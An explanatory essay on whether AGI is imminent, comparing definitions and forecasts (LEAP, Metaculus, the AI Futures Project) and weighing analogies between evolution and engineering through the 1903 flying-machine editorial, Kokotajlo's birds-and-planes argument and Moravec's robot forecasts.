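# Is AGI imminent? Forecasts that compare slow evolution with fast engineering and deployment

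## What forecasters mean by AGI, and the timescales they compare

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work, unlike a system that only plays chess or reads X-rays. Forecasters disagree about when AGI will exist, and their arguments often compare the speed of evolution with that of engineering. Natural selection took roughly 600 million years to get from the first nervous systems to humans. Engineers have worked on digital computers for about eighty years, and most of the AI progress the public has noticed came in the last fifteen. Some people conclude from this contrast that AGI is close. Others reply that the two processes are too different for the comparison to support any date, or that AGI, once built, would still take decades to change how people work.

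Part of this disagreement comes from the word AGI itself, which different forecasters attach to quite different machines.

### Definitions in use

The AI Futures Project, a small research group that publishes forecasts of AI development, has mostly stopped using the term "AGI". Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses it only as a loose label for AI that can do almost everything, and relies mainly on narrower milestones. The post also cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 under one wording (machines outperform humans at every possible task) and 2116 under another (all human occupations become fully automatable). A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording of the question.

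The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and "superforecasters" (people with strong records at prediction) through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In "every primarily non-physical occupation", it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

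A footnote to the same post instead defines AGI's arrival as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version raises the standard from the 90th percentile to the best human, drops the cost limit, and no longer requires the system to cover every occupation. The institute prints the two-part version beside its results, so that version is the safer one to attach to LEAP's dates. Panelists forecast whether, and when, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than forecasting its arrival directly, so each answer is partly a guess about other people's opinions.

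Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and build up a scored record, has two AGI questions with very different bars. The easier one now goes by the name "weakly general AI". In its earlier wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* required a single system that could do four things:

- pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from person) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
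- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns a reader can only resolve with common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

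A typical graduate could do all of this easily, according to the question. The system also has to be unified, so a bundle of four separate programs would not count. It must be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report on its progress in the game.

The harder Metaculus question is about the first "general AI system". Its first criterion, as copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, is a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio and are told to ask difficult questions. The Metaculus question also requires robotic skill (assembling a model car from written instructions), which LEAP leaves out. Some forecasters doubt that the criteria are demanding enough. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a rigid model, unable to create truly novel capabilities for itself, could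 meet the criteria. The market's price for "too weak" was 76%, but it uses play money and had very little staked in it.

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by the people an AI could replace. The earliest is the Automated Coder, which the group described in August 2026 as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) extends the idea to research as a whole. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it at roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and use AI ones than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Besides coding, a SAR needs "research taste", which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In the group's 2025 model, a SAR must match this skill requirement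 using 1% of the company's computing power, and must also be able to do all the coding using 5%.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is the broader milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model's test is a thought experiment in which someone drops the system into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system counts as TED-AI if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power. Lifland and colleagues shorten this to AIs that can automate all white-collar work, which is a slightly bigger claim because plenty of white-collar work is not remote. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses "AGI" for something close to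 TED-AI, a system that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that last for months.

### One imagined system under five definitions

Suppose an AI company builds a system and keeps it for its own use. The system runs on a small share of the company's chips. It writes all of the company's code and picks experiments as well as the company's best scientist. It is mediocre at tax law and architecture. Its training data included several hundred old SAT papers, and nobody has connected it to a robot.

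| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | Met | The company could dispense with its human researchers |
| TED-AI | Not met | Too many remote jobs remain beyond it |
| LEAP's AGI | Not met | The company does not sell it, and it falls short in several occupations |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Not met | It saw far more than ten SAT exams in training |
| Metaculus, general AI system | Not met | It has shown no robotic skill |

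If the company then broadens the system until it can take over any remote job, and sells it for eight times the wage of the person it replaces, the system becomes a TED-AI. It still fails LEAP's definition, but only because of its price, so cheaper chips could make it meet the definition without any change in what it can do. It also still fails the "weakly general" question because of those exam papers, so the least demanding question may not resolve first.

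None of these definitions exactly matches the abilities that evolution gave humans. No person would meet LEAP's definition, because nobody outperforms strong professionals in every office job. People can also walk, climb, cook and find their way through a forest, none of which LEAP's AGI would need to do. A forecaster who uses the history of the human brain to predict when AGI will arrive therefore has to say which human abilities the target includes.

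### How to read a forecast

Most AGI forecasts give a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A median date is not very informative without the spread around it. An old snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, with 1,421 forecasters, has a median in late November 2031. A quarter of the probability falls before June 2027 and another quarter after April 2042, including 2.3% after the end of 2199. The middle half of that forecast therefore covers nearly fifteen years and extends more than twice as far after the median as before it. For a group such as LEAP, "median" can also describe a person: "the median expert" is the one in the middle when the answers are put in order.

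A conditional forecast holds only if something else is true, and readers often lose the condition. LEAP's median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Only on the assumption that this happens does the Forecasting Research Institute report a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Putting the condition back means multiplying:

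$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

The unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore 40%, not 50%. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability is $0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625$, halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, which linear interpolation puts at around 2057. This is rough, since medians across a panel do not multiply exactly. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for SAR has a different sort of condition, that nobody deliberately slows AI development down by much. If governments or companies did so, a late arrival would not show that the forecast was wrong.

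### Training, inference and FLOP

Arguments about evolution and AI involve very large numbers, so writers compare them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so $10^{25}$ is three orders of magnitude larger than $10^{22}$, or a thousand times as large.

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s (operations per second) measures speed. A modern AI chip performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. At full speed, a job of $10^{25}$ FLOP would take one such chip $10^{10}$ seconds, a little over 300 years, while 100,000 chips would finish it in about 28 hours. Real projects run well below full speed, but spending more on chips can still greatly shorten a job.

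Developers use this computing power for training and inference. During training, a program processes huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference means running the finished model each time someone uses it. A developer pays for training once and for inference with every use, so LEAP can set a price limit on inference without setting one on training.

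Forecasters who use the brain as a benchmark have to choose between the computing needed to run a system like it and the computing needed to train one. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, used the first measure, reasoning from the number of operations a brain performs per second. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a brain. Evolution can be compared with training because it produced the brain, but the comparison is loose because a newborn still has decades of learning ahead.

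### Natural selection as a search, and its dates

Natural selection works as an undirected search. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes make offspring differ from their parents (variation), and the offspring pass many of these differences on to their own young (inheritance). Some variants leave more surviving descendants (differential survival), so their genes become more common, and the next generation varies from there. Over enough generations, this process can produce an eye or a brain.

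Natural selection is slow for reasons that do not all apply to engineers. Each round takes a generation, which in humans means twenty years or more. Every intermediate form has to survive and breed, so a species cannot become much worse now in order to become better later. Selection also favors reproductive success rather than intelligence, so a larger brain that uses more food than it helps its owner find will tend to disappear. Training a neural network also consists of many small changes, but the training program calculates how to change all the parameters together to reduce the error, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they help.

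| Event | Years before 2026 | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| First nervous systems | About 600 million | Nerve tissue rarely fossilises, so estimates differ by tens of millions of years |
| Split between the human and chimpanzee lines | About 6 to 7 million | Genetic differences and a few fossils; some estimates are older |
| *Homo sapiens* | About 300,000 | Fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco |
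| Writing | About 5,300 | Clay tablets from Mesopotamia |
| Electronic digital computers | About 80 | Machines of the 1940s |
| Deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) becomes the leading method | 14 | A neural network's wide win in a 2012 image-recognition contest |

The size of the contrast depends on when each count starts. Six hundred million years of evolution against fourteen years of engineering gives a ratio of about 43 million. Counting from the chimpanzee split and the first computers gives about 80,000, which falls to about 1,200 if the engineering count also includes the five thousand years of written mathematics and science that came before. All three ratios favour engineering, but they compare the time evolution took to produce human intelligence with the time spent so far on a project that, by most of the definitions above, has not yet reached AGI.

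### Three questions behind the comparison

People use the evolutionary comparison to estimate how hard intelligence is to make, how soon engineers will make it, and how fast it will spread once they have.

The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider the difficulty of AGI. They examine whether evolution's success shows that AGI is achievable at all, given that only creatures on a planet where evolution succeeded could ask the question. Cotra's "evolution anchor" estimates the difficulty as the computation, in FLOP, needed to repeat evolution's whole search. The step from ape to human is also relevant, because it took roughly 1% of the time since the first nervous systems. This might mean that most of the difficult development happened before that step.

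Forecasting a date also requires an estimate of how fast engineers progress. In 1903, a newspaper based its estimate on the pace of evolution and forecast that a flying machine might take a million years. Moravec expected robots to retrace the path of animal evolution, but much faster. Cotra gets a date from her estimate by adding assumptions about how quickly computing power grows. People who expect a sudden jump in AI also cite the step from apes to humans when discussing its pace. Other evidence about timing doesn't rely on biology, including surveys, forecasting models, and METR's measurement of the pace of progress inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

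Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, separates the time until a system with particular capabilities exists from the time until it affects the physical world. The argument for expecting AGI to spread quickly is that a company can copy a trained model as a file, whereas a gene spreads only as fast as its carriers have children. The argument for slow spread is that firms and people take a long time to change their habits around a new tool.

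The definitions also differ in this way. LEAP's definition requires AGI to be on the market at a tolerable price, so it already includes some deployment, whereas a SAR could exist inside one company before any outsider had used it. It is therefore logically possible for SAR to arrive in 2027, which Lifland and colleagues think likely, and LEAP's AGI in 2050. But Lifland and colleagues expect a much shorter gap, since they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

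## The 1903 forecast that a flying machine would take a million years

The best-known attempt to predict a machine's arrival from the pace of evolution was about aircraft. On 7 October 1903, a catapult on a houseboat launched the Aerodrome, a full-sized powered aircraft designed by Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution. It fell straight into the Potomac River. Two days later, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, an unsigned New York Times editorial, suggested that a machine that really flew might be one million to ten million years away. Wilbur and Orville Wright flew one 69 days later, on 17 December.

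### The editorial's reasoning

The writer accepted that Langley's equations were probably right and blamed the construction. Parts made of wood, iron and canvas never quite match the calculations, and the writer thought a flying machine could tolerate much less error than other machines. This was a reasonable objection for 1903. The forecast itself came from a second argument, about birds:

1. Birds became able to fly gradually, over a great many generations.
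2. A bird with rudimentary wings might need 1,000 years to fly easily, and a bird with no wings 10,000.
3. A bird wants to fly and keeps trying, so its own effort helps the process along. A machine is "passive matter" and contributes nothing.
4. Mathematicians and mechanics would therefore need far longer than the birds did, perhaps one to ten million years.

Both ends of the forecast are the bird figures multiplied by 1,000, and the writer gave no reason for choosing that number.

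The bird figures are also far too small. Birds have existed for about 100 million years, as the palaeontologist Benton Walters told Gizmodo, and their ancestors must have taken much longer than 10,000 years to develop wings. But correcting the figures makes the forecast worse, so the main error is probably elsewhere. If flight took ten million years to evolve, the same multiplier gives ten billion years for the machine.

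The error is in the third step. A bird that practises flying may strengthen its muscles, but its chicks do not inherit the improvement. Engineers try, fail, work out why and pass on what they learned. The writer credited this advantage to the birds and so multiplied by 1,000 when there was better reason to divide. Dividing would not have made the method reliable, though. Ten million years divided by 1,000 is still 10,000 years, and nobody in 1903 had grounds for choosing any particular divisor.

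The forecast also did not account for how much of the work was already done. The Experimental Aircraft Association's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* lists the earlier steps. A ten-year-old boy rode in one of George Cayley's gliders in 1849, Clément Ader's steam-powered machine hopped about 50 feet in 1890, and Otto Lilienthal and Octave Chanute were making regular controlled glider flights during the 1890s. People working on the problem measured progress in months. In a letter reproduced with *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, written after he heard about the Wrights' 59-second flight, the French experimenter Ferdinand Ferber said that the winter break in the Wrights' trials gave their rivals "a respite of six months".

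Experts who did not argue from birds were wrong too. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, said in 1902 that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful, as EAA records. The astronomer Simon Newcomb published a case against human flight on 22 October 1903, according to *They Wouldn't Believe*. The editorial shows that one way of forecasting from evolution fails badly, but some of its error was pessimism that many educated people shared.

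### Why evolution's elapsed time misleads

Natural selection had to produce flight through small random changes, with living animals at every intermediate stage. *The Langley Aerodrome* (Langley, 1902) describes building everything so light that it was on the edge of breaking. When something broke, Langley's team found the weakest part and strengthened it. The full-sized Aerodrome crashed twice, the second time in December 1903, and its pilot, Charles Manly, survived both crashes. Animals whose wings failed like that would have left no descendants to improve on them.

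Unlike natural selection, engineers can also plan ahead. The Wrights tested their ideas on kites, gliders and small wings in a wind tunnel before they tried powered flight, and they could work on a part that would be useless until another part was ready.

One lineage of animals cannot copy another's design. Powered flight evolved independently in birds, bats and the extinct pterosaurs, according to the University of Bristol's *Most birds have not evolved optimal wing-shapes for flight, study finds* (2026). The Wrights, by contrast, had read Lilienthal, Chanute and Langley, and could use a type of petrol engine that others had developed for other purposes.

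Much of evolution's time was not spent improving flight. In the Bristol study, Walters and his colleagues generated a grid of possible wing shapes, calculated how well each would perform in different styles of flight, and placed 1,139 real bird wings on the resulting performance map. Most fell in the middle or lower parts. Even albatrosses and terns, which are famous for long journeys, did not have the best shapes. Walters explained that "good enough is good enough", and he does not expect a broad trend towards better wings. The Jackson School of Geosciences' *Shape of Bird Wings Depends on Ancestors More Than Flight Style* describes an earlier study, which found that kinship predicts wing shape better than the way a bird flies. A species can therefore go millions of years with a mediocre wing, and counting those years as work on the problem makes flight look harder than it was.

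Birds also had to evolve abilities that the Wrights' aircraft did not need. A bird must grow from an egg, feed itself, replace damaged feathers and reproduce, while the Wrights built their aircraft and repaired it when it broke.

These differences all suggest that elapsed time overstates the difficulty for engineers. But it could also understate the difficulty, because evolution tests huge numbers of animals at once and may fit far more trials into a year than any workshop. Cotra's evolution anchor accounts for this by counting the computation in the search instead of the years.

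### Kokotajlo's argument from birds and planes

Sceptics about AGI often use evolution more carefully than the editorial writer did. They name something the brain does that engineers cannot reproduce, such as learning from very few examples, and point out that evolution took a very long time to produce it. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), argued that such facts are almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build. He was writing about "transformative AI", which usually means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but his argument applies equally to AGI.

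He asks the reader to suppose that a simple neural network could match human intelligence if it were ten times the size of a human brain and had ten times as much training. Human brains would still look as they do now, because a brain ten times larger would need far more energy and would not fit through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators more chances. Selection would instead favour a compact, intricate brain with many built-in instincts. Some of the intricacy may also exist to make people pursue survival and reproduction, and have little to do with intelligence.

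Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes the point precisely. Let "easy" mean that a crude design would work, and "hard" that it would not:

$$\frac{P(\text{easy}\mid\text{intricate brain})}{P(\text{hard}\mid\text{intricate brain})}=\frac{P(\text{easy})}{P(\text{hard})}\times\frac{P(\text{intricate brain}\mid\text{easy})}{P(\text{intricate brain}\mid\text{hard})}$$

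Suppose someone starts out thinking "easy" is 50% likely, and would expect an intricate brain with 95% probability if "easy" were true and 99% if "hard" were true (both numbers are invented for illustration). The last fraction is then 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and their belief in "easy" falls from 50% to 49%.

Sceptics can still make a good argument from some property of the brain, but Kokotajlo thinks they must show that AI needs the property and that engineers will not find it soon after they have enough computing power. He sketched such an argument about learning from few examples. Running a company or leading an army provides little data, and decades of research had not produced machines that learned as efficiently as people. He thought this was a good argument but did not accept it, partly because he had not checked its claims. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an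 equally plausible but wrong argument about the energy efficiency or steering of aircraft.

### Engine power and computing power

So far this only removes an argument for expecting AGI to be distant. Kokotajlo also draws on the history of engines for some evidence that AGI could be near. An aircraft engine has to lift its own weight as well as the rest of the machine, so flight depends on its power-to-weight ratio, the power it delivers per kilogram. If the ratio is too low, no design will fly. As it rises, less efficient designs start to work, so inventors need fewer clever ideas.

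In the analogy, the size of a neural network and the length of its training take the place of engine power, and both depend on computing power. Kokotajlo claims that scaling up makes a working design easier to find, not that it makes a bad design work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine a hundred times more powerful. Kokotajlo's benchmark for flight was the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, and his benchmark for AI was a network as large as the human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime.

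Kokotajlo's research assistant collected power-to-weight figures for historical engines and plotted them by date. The ratio rose over time and reached that of bird muscle around the time the Wrights flew. Kokotajlo says he had guessed this relationship before seeing the data. The data are rough, because many of the steam-engine figures include the weight of a whole locomotive and the figure for muscle comes from one species of bird. He concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, while engines determined the decade in which it was invented.

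Wilbur Wright, by contrast, said in a 1901 lecture that once someone solved balance and steering, "all other difficulties are of minor importance". The lecture, which HackerNoon reprints as *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, describes a machine that had lifted itself off the ground nearly ten years earlier and then crashed because its operators could not balance or steer it. In a longer extract in *The Wright Brothers*, he also says that engineers already knew how to build engines that were light and powerful enough. The events of 1903 support him. The Aerodrome fell into the river twice with a 52-horsepower engine, while the Wrights flew with 12 horsepower.

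The two accounts are compatible if Kokotajlo's claim is only about decades. According to Wright, engines were good enough by the early 1890s, and control took about ten more years. Ten years is very short compared with the time evolution takes, but a delay of that length is a large part of what AGI forecasters disagree about.

### Objections to the analogy

Kokotajlo may have picked flight because it succeeded. One reader of his post suggested nuclear fusion as a counterexample. The sun shows that fusion works, and physicists have long known that the key variables are temperature, pressure and control of the plasma, yet no fusion plant supplies electricity to the public. Flight may also be unusually easy to copy, since it evolved several times, while human-level intelligence evolved once. Kokotajlo himself called the case weak evidence and wanted a broader study of machines with biological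 counterparts. Without such a study, nobody knows whether flight or fusion is more typical.

Flight also has a much clearer test of success than AGI. A glider pilot finds out within seconds whether a new wing works. Nobody doubts that aircraft fly now, though people still dispute who flew first, because a "first flight" has to be powered, controlled and sustained. Some credit Ader in 1890 or Alberto Santos-Dumont in 1906, dates only sixteen years apart. Definitions of AGI differ much more. If "flight" meant doing most of what a bird can do, as AGI means doing most of what people can do, engineers would still not have achieved it, because no aircraft can land on a twig, catch its own food and raise young.

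A third difference is that aircraft designers knew what they needed to produce. Lift is an upward force, so they could measure it in pounds and compare it with the weight of the machine. Intelligence has no such unit, and a system that scores well on one test may not do well at other work. I think this is the most serious of the three objections, because it affects whether engineers can tell how close they are. Still, the designers' knowledge was far from complete. Kokotajlo cites an account of early observers who watched buzzards soar without flapping and imagined that the birds drew some mysterious upward essence from the air. The Wrights did not need a full theory of birds, but they did need to measure what a wing was doing, and they made their own measurements because they found the published aerodynamic figures unreliable.

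Modern AI also differs from birds and early aircraft in how it gets its abilities. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2025 interview quoted by Willison that developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals, because they train models to imitate what humans have put on the internet. The Wrights had no comparable way to copy a bird's skill. Imitating human work gives AI developers a head start that evolution never had, but it also makes the brain a less reliable guide to which tasks will be easy or hard for their systems.

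### Where nature is still ahead

Engineers have not overtaken evolution in every aspect of flight. AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, compared the energy efficiency of two animals and a range of aircraft on two measures. The first is the distance travelled per unit of energy. The second multiplies that distance by the weight moved, which accounts for the heavier loads that large aircraft carry. The table shows the project's central estimates for five of the fliers.

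| Flier | Weight × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer (1903) | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar-powered drone) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

On distance alone, the monarch is roughly 200 times better than the best machine. It weighs about half a gram, and nobody has built an aircraft that light able to cross a continent as monarchs do. On the other measure, the Zephyr is about 50 times better than the albatross.

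The result depends heavily on which machines the researchers included. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) shows animals leading on both measures before the researchers added the Zephyr in 2022. The researchers had no data on very small drones, which might narrow the butterfly's lead. They also did not count the energy that the animals got from the wind or that the Zephyr got from sunlight.

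The Wright Flyer was about 50 times less efficient than an albatross at moving weight, but it was still an aeroplane. The first AGI could be just as inefficient compared with a human brain, which runs on roughly 20 watts. LEAP's definition of AGI includes a price limit, so under that definition the inefficiency could delay AGI's arrival.

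## Moravec's forecast that robots would retrace animal evolution

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, thought that people could design minds faster than natural selection had. He estimated that sixty people working at his own speed would need fifty years to program an adult mind by hand, which he considered too slow. Turing (1950) therefore proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. He did not expect anyone to get the machine right at the first attempt, but an experimenter could teach one version, see how well it learned, change it and try again.

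Turing compared this process with evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement replaces natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster, partly because survival is a slow measure of whether a change helps. An experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can also think of a change that might fix it, while evolution depends on random mutations.

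Turing did not say how much faster than evolution the experimenter would be, but Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University eventually estimated about ten million times. He published his main forecasts in *Mind Children* (1988) and revised them several times over the next twenty years. The forecasts rest on two calculations, one about the computing power of brains and the other about evolutionary time.

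### From the retina to the whole brain

The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does some processing before it sends signals to the brain. It detects edges and motion, and Moravec had spent years writing robot vision programs that did the same. He could therefore ask how much computing a machine needs to match a known piece of nerve tissue. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that the retina handles about a million small patches of the image ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

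$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

This is 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he multiplied again:

$$10^9 \times 10^5 = 10^{14} \text{ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS}$$

The second step is much weaker than the first, because it assumes that the rest of the brain needs as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina does. In 1988, Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got ten trillion ($10^{13}$) instructions per second. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) explains that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by those counts would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000, giving one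 trillion instructions per second, a hundredth of the figure he got by volume.

Moravec tried to support his estimate of the brain's computing power with an example from chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when playing chess, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two players about equal. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

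### Turning computing power into dates

Moravec estimated a date by comparing this target with the growth of computing power. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computer performance had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. According to Moravec, AI programs in 1998 typically ran on about 500 MIPS. Reaching the target would take 200,000 times more computing power, or between 17 and 18 doublings. That would take until about 2016 if power doubled every year, 2024 if every 18 months, and 2033 if every two years. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach the target before 2030.

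With steady doubling, even a large error in the brain estimate changes the date relatively little. If the brain needed 100 times more computing than Moravec thought, the date would be less than seven years later at the fastest of these rates and about 13 years later at the slowest.

Moravec attributed AI's long record of disappointment to a lack of computing power. Computers became far cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but researchers used the savings to buy more machines rather than more powerful ones. A typical AI program still ran on about 1 MIPS, which he estimated was enough to match an insect at best. His Stanford colleague John McCarthy, a pioneer of the field, believed instead that existing computers lacked only the right programs.

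### Four generations of robot

In the magazine article *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) estimated that the first animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and brains as capable as a guppy's about 200 million years later. He thought robots had made similar progress in about 20 years, which makes engineering ten million times faster. At that rate, robots should match the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry in another 35 years, by about 2038. He acknowledged that the calculation works only if evolutionary time "roughly estimates engineering difficulty".

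The editorial writer of 1903 made the same assumption but multiplied, whereas Moravec divided. Moravec at least took his divisor from something that had happened, though it was a single case and depended on his judgement that robots had reached the level of a guppy. That judgement was rather loose. In 2003 he put a guppy at about 1,000 MIPS and found that personal computers had just caught up with it. In the 2008 version of Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, he put it at about 10,000 MIPS, and personal computers had again just caught up.

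Moravec expected four generations of "universal" robots, each with the abilities of a more advanced animal than the last. The table combines the computing power and dates from his 2003 article with the evolutionary intervals from the preface to his book *Robot*, which he posted online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*. The last column shows the evolutionary interval divided by the ten years Moravec allows for each generation in the preface.

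| Generation | Main ability | MIPS | Forecast date | Time evolution took | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard-like | Finding its way around, simple chores | 10,000 | 2020 | 300 million years | 30 million |
| Mouse-like | Adapting and learning from reward | 300,000 | About 2033 | 150 million years | 15 million |
| Monkey-like | Rehearsing actions in its imagination | 10 million | About 2043 | 70 million years | 7 million |
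| Human-like | Abstract reasoning | 300 million | About 2053 | 50 million years | 5 million |

The robots' speed relative to evolution, shown in the last column, falls by a factor of six because Moravec spaced the generations by computing power. Each robot in the 2003 version needs roughly 30 times as much as the one before, which takes about ten years when power doubles every two years. The ten-million figure is therefore a rough average, and evolutionary time has very little effect on the schedule. This also explains how the same article could give 2038 by one method and about 2053 by the other.

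Moravec wrote in the preface that his timescale was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run". He also admitted that the household robots he had hoped for in 1988 had not appeared, because customers did not want the first machines and the companies that made them failed.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children*, Moravec pointed out that computers could play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult's level, yet could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. The economist Ege Erdil gives a typical example in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at picking out the cats until the 2010s.

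Moravec's explanation was that animals whose sight or balance failed them tended to die, so natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to improve those abilities. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". People are bad at it, so a machine does not have to be very good to beat them. For example, William Shanks spent several years calculating π to 707 decimal places, which he published in 1873, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989, according to *The Universal Robot*, a computer being tested produced more than a billion digits in a few months.

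The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox is true. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he argues that nobody has tested it, that the evolutionary explanation is dubious, and that the saying mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Telling day from night in a photograph is easy for people and machines, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both, so neither makes an interesting example. If researchers mainly talk about tasks where people and machines differ, they will see an inverse relationship between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines, even if none exists across all tasks.

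The paradox also conflicts with Moravec's own schedule. In the 1998 paper, he compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social skills on the peaks. By this account, computers should match mathematicians well before they match cleaners. But in his schedule, robots acquire these abilities in the opposite order, with abstract reasoning last.

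Moravec thought general reasoning would have to be built on a robot's detailed simulation of the physical world, so robots with monkey-like abilities would have to come before those with human-like ones. Early programs could reason in narrow fields, but their symbols meant nothing until a person interpreted them. A medical program, for example, needed someone to examine the patient and type in the symptoms.

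### The forecast against the results of 2026

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Graphics cards costing around $1,000 now perform more than 100 trillion of the low-precision operations that neural networks use per second. The writer Gwern has called Moravec's prediction "remarkably accurate", citing his older figure of ten trillion, and computers have passed both that and his later figure of 100 trillion. An instruction on a 1998 computer is not equivalent to a low-precision multiplication, but even a tenfold correction would not move the date by many years.

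This does not show that $10^{14}$ operations per second is enough for human intelligence. That figure is also an estimate of the computing power needed to run a mind, whereas Cotra's evolution anchor concerns the computing needed to find one. Moravec did expect training to take more computing power than running a mind, and imagined factory supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's own computer. A cluster of 100,000 modern AI chips has about a million times the power he estimated for a brain.

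AI has advanced in mathematics much faster than Moravec forecast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems collected by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The best model solved about 5% of them when the set launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected many faulty problems in between and cut the set from 50 to 43. But no plausible correction could account for most of the rise.

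A stronger result followed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Two organisations from the Lean community certified it the next day, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement that they had "full confidence" in it. Several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Because Lean would also accept a valid proof of a different theorem, other tools had been used to confirm that this one proved the Riemann hypothesis.

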